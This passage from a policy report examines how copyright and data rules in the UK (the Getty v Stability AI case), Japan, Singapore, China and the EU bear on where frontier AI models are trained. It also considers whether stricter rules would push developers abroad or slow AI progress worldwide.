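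The filing interprets present copyright law, which Congress can change, so even a complete victory for OpenAI would not prevent a consent law such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But the president would have to sign the bill, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. An administration that objects to paid licences for copyrighted text is unlikely to accept a law that also requires consent from everyone the text describes. The department objects that American companies would have to pay for text while competitors in countries with weaker protection for American copyright would not, and this objection would apply even more strongly to the bill.

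## Training in countries with looser rules

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers only copying within its borders. A developer can therefore try to get around a national restriction by copying and training in a country with looser rules, and its foreign competitors may never have been subject to the restriction. The closest thing to a test of this strategy is *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which a British company avoided a ruling on its training because its computers were abroad.

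### How Getty's claim about training fell away

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI in London, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that at least some of the training data came from Getty's websites, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). UK law also favoured Getty in one respect, because commercial training in the UK requires a licence, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains.

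Getty's difficulty was that the copying took place abroad. Academic researchers in Germany had developed the first version of Stable Diffusion on a cluster of computers that Stability rented from Amazon outside the UK. By Stability's account, those computers downloaded and stored the pictures and made temporary copies in the chips' memory during training.

Stability asked the court in July 2023 to throw out Getty's claim about training. The judge, Joanna Smith, refused that December, which gave Getty about 18 months before the trial to find evidence that some of the training had happened in Britain. Getty questioned Stability's witnesses at the trial in June 2025, then dropped the claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no such evidence. Stability was registered in the UK and had developers there, but the location of the computing was still "fatal" to the claim, according to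 the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026).

Smith never decided whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. She had the final order state that Getty pursued the claim until closing arguments and then abandoned it, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on it (the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)).

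The suit did not noticeably slow Stability's releases. The company published two larger versions of Stable Diffusion in July and November 2023, and by the final order in December 2025 it had retired every version at issue. By then each side had spent over £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Stability's staff had considered a worse outcome in June 2022, when they discussed in an internal chat whether a legal fight might leave them with only public-domain data to train on.

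*Getty Images v Stability AI*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, points out an irony in this result. On paper, the UK protects copyright owners better than countries with broad exceptions do, but that protection gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, and the owners then cannot sue in Britain over the training.

### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty's second argument was aimed at companies that copy works abroad and bring the results into the UK. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an "article" that it has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because making the model had involved copying Getty's photographs.

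Smith accepted part of this. She held that an article could be an electronic file, and not only a physical object as Stability had argued, because otherwise the law would not protect authors against people who copy and sell their work only in electronic form.

But she also held that an infringing copy must be a copy, at least for a moment. In an earlier case about video games, a memory chip had counted as one during the fraction of a second when it held part of a game. Stable Diffusion's parameters had never held any of Getty's pictures, and training had only adjusted the parameters in response to them. An expert witness supported this by comparing sizes. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the parameter file for the early versions was 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller. That is less than one byte for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures.

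This reasoning may not protect every language model. The experts agreed that image models can memorise some pictures and reproduce them almost exactly, but Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's pictures. Someone who could show that a model reproduces their text would have a better argument. A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* ruled against OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics.

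Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. She called it "novel and important" and thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot revive the abandoned claim about training.

If Getty wins, any model trained on unlicensed material could infringe copyright when someone downloads it in the UK, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) notes. Smith found that people in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that each download would count as an import. But she also found that using a model through a website hosted abroad could never count as one, because no copy of the model reaches the user. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only in this way.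 A Getty victory would therefore threaten companies that publish their models for download, such as DeepSeek, but barely affect the leading American developers.

### The rules in Japan and Singapore

Japan has some of the loosest rules. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work, as far as necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article gives information analysis as an example. It covers commercial developers, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

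The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database sold for analysis. A newspaper that blocks crawlers and sells its archive as training data might also be able to object. The exception also does not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works. These limits would matter for deliberate imitation of one artist or for a commercial news archive, but hardly for the billions of ordinary pages in a pretraining set.

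Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out bypassing a paywall, and must not knowingly work from an infringing copy. It may use the copy only for analysis, and may share it only to check results or for joint research. But the Act voids any contract term that would remove the exception, so a website cannot forbid the copying in its terms of use.

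| | Commercial training without a licence | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Not in general |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access | No, and contrary contract terms are void |
| European Union | Allowed with lawful access | Yes, by opting out |
| United Kingdom | Not allowed | The owner has to agree first |

Anthropic's pirated library would have been as much of a problem under Singapore's rules as it was in California. Those rules would help a developer much more with ordinary web pages, because terms of use that forbid crawling cover about half the text in the datasets that Longpre and colleagues studied.

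### What China has required of developers

Chinese law looks stricter than Japan's. China's copyright law has no exception for text and data mining, and none of its other exceptions clearly covers commercial training. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should also avoid collecting pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers.

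The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model for research without following them, and must satisfy the regulator only before launching a public service. Political control seems to matter more than copyright in these checks. Under the 2024 standard, a developer must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes content the government considers subversive.

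Chinese courts have mostly dealt with what models produce. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the website to prevent such pictures, for example by filtering keywords. The rights holder also asked for its pictures to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the website had used another company's model. Later that year a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable for letting users share a model add-on that drew the same character, and awarded 30,000 yuan.

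A developer could easily pay such sums. The required filters also affect only the finished service, much like the filters that European regulators accept. China's rules would no longer count as loose if its courts began ordering developers to license all their text, but nothing in these rulings suggests that they will.

### What would have to move

Opponents of restrictions argue that a country with strict rules would drive its developers away. They say the country would lose jobs, tax revenue and influence over the technology, and the world would get the same models at about the same time. The argument holds only if moving is easy and developers would rather move than comply.

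*Getty* suggests that staff can write the code in their own country and run it on rented computers abroad. The data is also easy to move. At about four bytes a token, the training mix for Olmo 3 is roughly 24 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry in just over five hours. A developer would still be liable for any copies it had already made at home, so it would need to crawl from abroad or download Common Crawl's archive there.

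Training repeatedly copies text into the chips' memory, so a developer that wanted to avoid any copying in a country would have to train abroad as well as crawl abroad. The main difficulty would be finding enough chips. Stability could rent what it needed from Amazon, but a frontier developer would need something like the 100,000 connected chips in the earlier retraining example, and few places outside the United States have that many to spare. More suitable sites are appearing, such as the data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced in the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2025, though electricity and money seem to explain those choices better than copyright does. Building a large data centre usually takes more than a year, so a sudden ban could delay an American developer even if it eventually moved. The American government also controls exports of advanced chips and could use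 that power to stop a company from leaving.

No frontier developer appears to have moved its training to escape a copyright or privacy law. Japan's copyright exception has been in force since 2019 and Singapore's since 2021, but neither country has become a center for frontier training. Anthropic stayed in the United States while facing a theoretical maximum of $72.4 billion in damages. Access to chips, investors and experienced researchers evidently matters more to developers than certainty about copyright.

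That record is weak evidence of what would happen under a much stricter law, because no frontier developer has yet had a strong reason to leave. American judges have mostly accepted training, and European rules deprive developers of only a few days' worth of text. A law that required consent for every page would give them far more reason to move, but it might also be written to cover training they do abroad. American courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct abroad unless Congress says otherwise, and a company with its headquarters and customers in California would find it hard to ignore an American judgment.

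The UK's experience gives the argument some support. Most AI models used there come from abroad, typically the United States, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*. Copyright is unlikely to be the main reason, since the UK also has less money and computing power for AI, and Google DeepMind develops frontier models from its London headquarters. But the government seems to have adjusted to training abroad. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) left the law unchanged. Policy is shifting from training models in the UK towards using models trained elsewhere, according to Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026). A British restriction on training therefore does little to slow frontier AI, and the government still wants British businesses to use the models.

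### If only American developers slowed down

A country that restricts scraping could also lose its lead in AI, even if no company moves abroad. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If American law held back American developers while Chinese developers carried on, the gap would shrink, and under a strict enough law the Chinese companies would overtake the American ones.

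The earlier estimates suggest roughly how strict the law would have to be. Honouring today's opt-outs would delay a developer by about four days, which is negligible next to a lead of months. A consent rule that removed 96% of the text would delay the developer by about 8.6 months, which could use up the whole lead.

The same comparison limits what an American law could achieve for people who want to slow AI everywhere. Once the unrestricted developers catch up, they set the pace, so:

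delay to the world's best model = the smaller of the law's delay and the lead over the best unrestricted developer

If the American lead were six months, a law that delayed every American developer by 8.6 months would delay the world's best model by only six months, and a law twice as strict would delay it no further. A European law would delay it even less, because no European company trains the world's best models and the law would have to act through American companies that sell in Europe.

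The formula assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present pace, but they might slow down. American companies have accused some of them of training on the answers of American models, and Chinese developers also learn from published American research. Slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy. They have also had trouble getting the most advanced chips, so they might take longer to overtake American companies than a lead measured in months suggests. But Chinese companies or the government might spend more if they saw a chance to get ahead. Some people who worry about AI would consider a close race more dangerous than a clear American lead.

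### Tying the rules to the market

The strongest answer to the relocation argument is to regulate the sale of a model instead of where it is trained. Countries already do this with cars, which must meet local emission limits wherever the factory is. If a developer had to follow a country's data rules to sell its model there, it would gain nothing in that market by training the model abroad.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to respect copyright opt-outs. *Recital 106*, part of the Act's introductory text, says they should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training where copyright rules are weaker.

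Recitals explain a law but do not bind anyone. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the phrase about other jurisdictions appears only in the recital, not in Article 53, which contains the duty itself. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and that law generally applies only to copying in the EU. A developer that did all its copying in Virginia could argue that it had not broken EU copyright law, so its policy had nothing to correct.

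The Commission could reply that Article 53 creates a separate duty for anyone entering the European market to honour opt-outs. Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and the duty would achieve little if it excluded the American companies whose models most Europeans use. This seems the more sensible reading, but a court would have to accept that legislators meant to extend a territorial right through product regulation. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, calls the reach of these provisions one of the most prominent uncertainties about the Act. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, finds a conflict between the EU's wish to set worldwide standards and the territorial basis of copyright.

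The experts who drafted the voluntary code of practice avoided the question. Early drafts suggested that duties would apply outside Europe, but the drafters later removed the references to Recital 106, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). Quintais told MLex that this was prudent while the law was uncertain.

The Commission has had the power to fine developers only since August 2026, and it does not seem to have imposed any fine or sales ban over training data so far. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Most leading American developers signed the code's copyright chapter, but Meta refused to sign any of the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A case against Meta or xAI would test the rule's reach better than the cooperation of companies that have already promised to comply.

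European courts can reach foreign developers more simply through the answers that the developers' chatbots give people in Europe. A claim about those answers, such as the one in *Like Company v. Google*, does not depend on where the model was trained, but it does not restrict training either.

British legislators have considered a rule like the EU's. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* describes an amendment to a data bill that would have required developers to follow UK copyright law wherever they trained, but Parliament left it out of the final Act in 2025. A House of Lords committee has since raised the problem of models trained in permissive countries, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*. According to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a commentary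 on the government's report, the government appears to be leaving the question to the courts and the Getty appeal.

Even if courts upheld a market rule, developers could leave the market. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. Honouring opt-outs would delay it by a few days, so it would comply. If the EU required consent for all training text, the developer could lose months of progress in every country, and might give up its European revenue instead. It could also sell Europeans a weaker model trained on licensed text and keep its best model for everyone else. Developers therefore have the most reason to withdraw when a rule is strict enough to cause a long delay.

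The leading developers would find it much harder to withdraw from the United States, where they have their headquarters and many of their customers. A rule that the United States and the EU enforced together would be even harder to avoid. It would constrain Chinese developers less, because they can earn money at home and publish their models for anyone to download.
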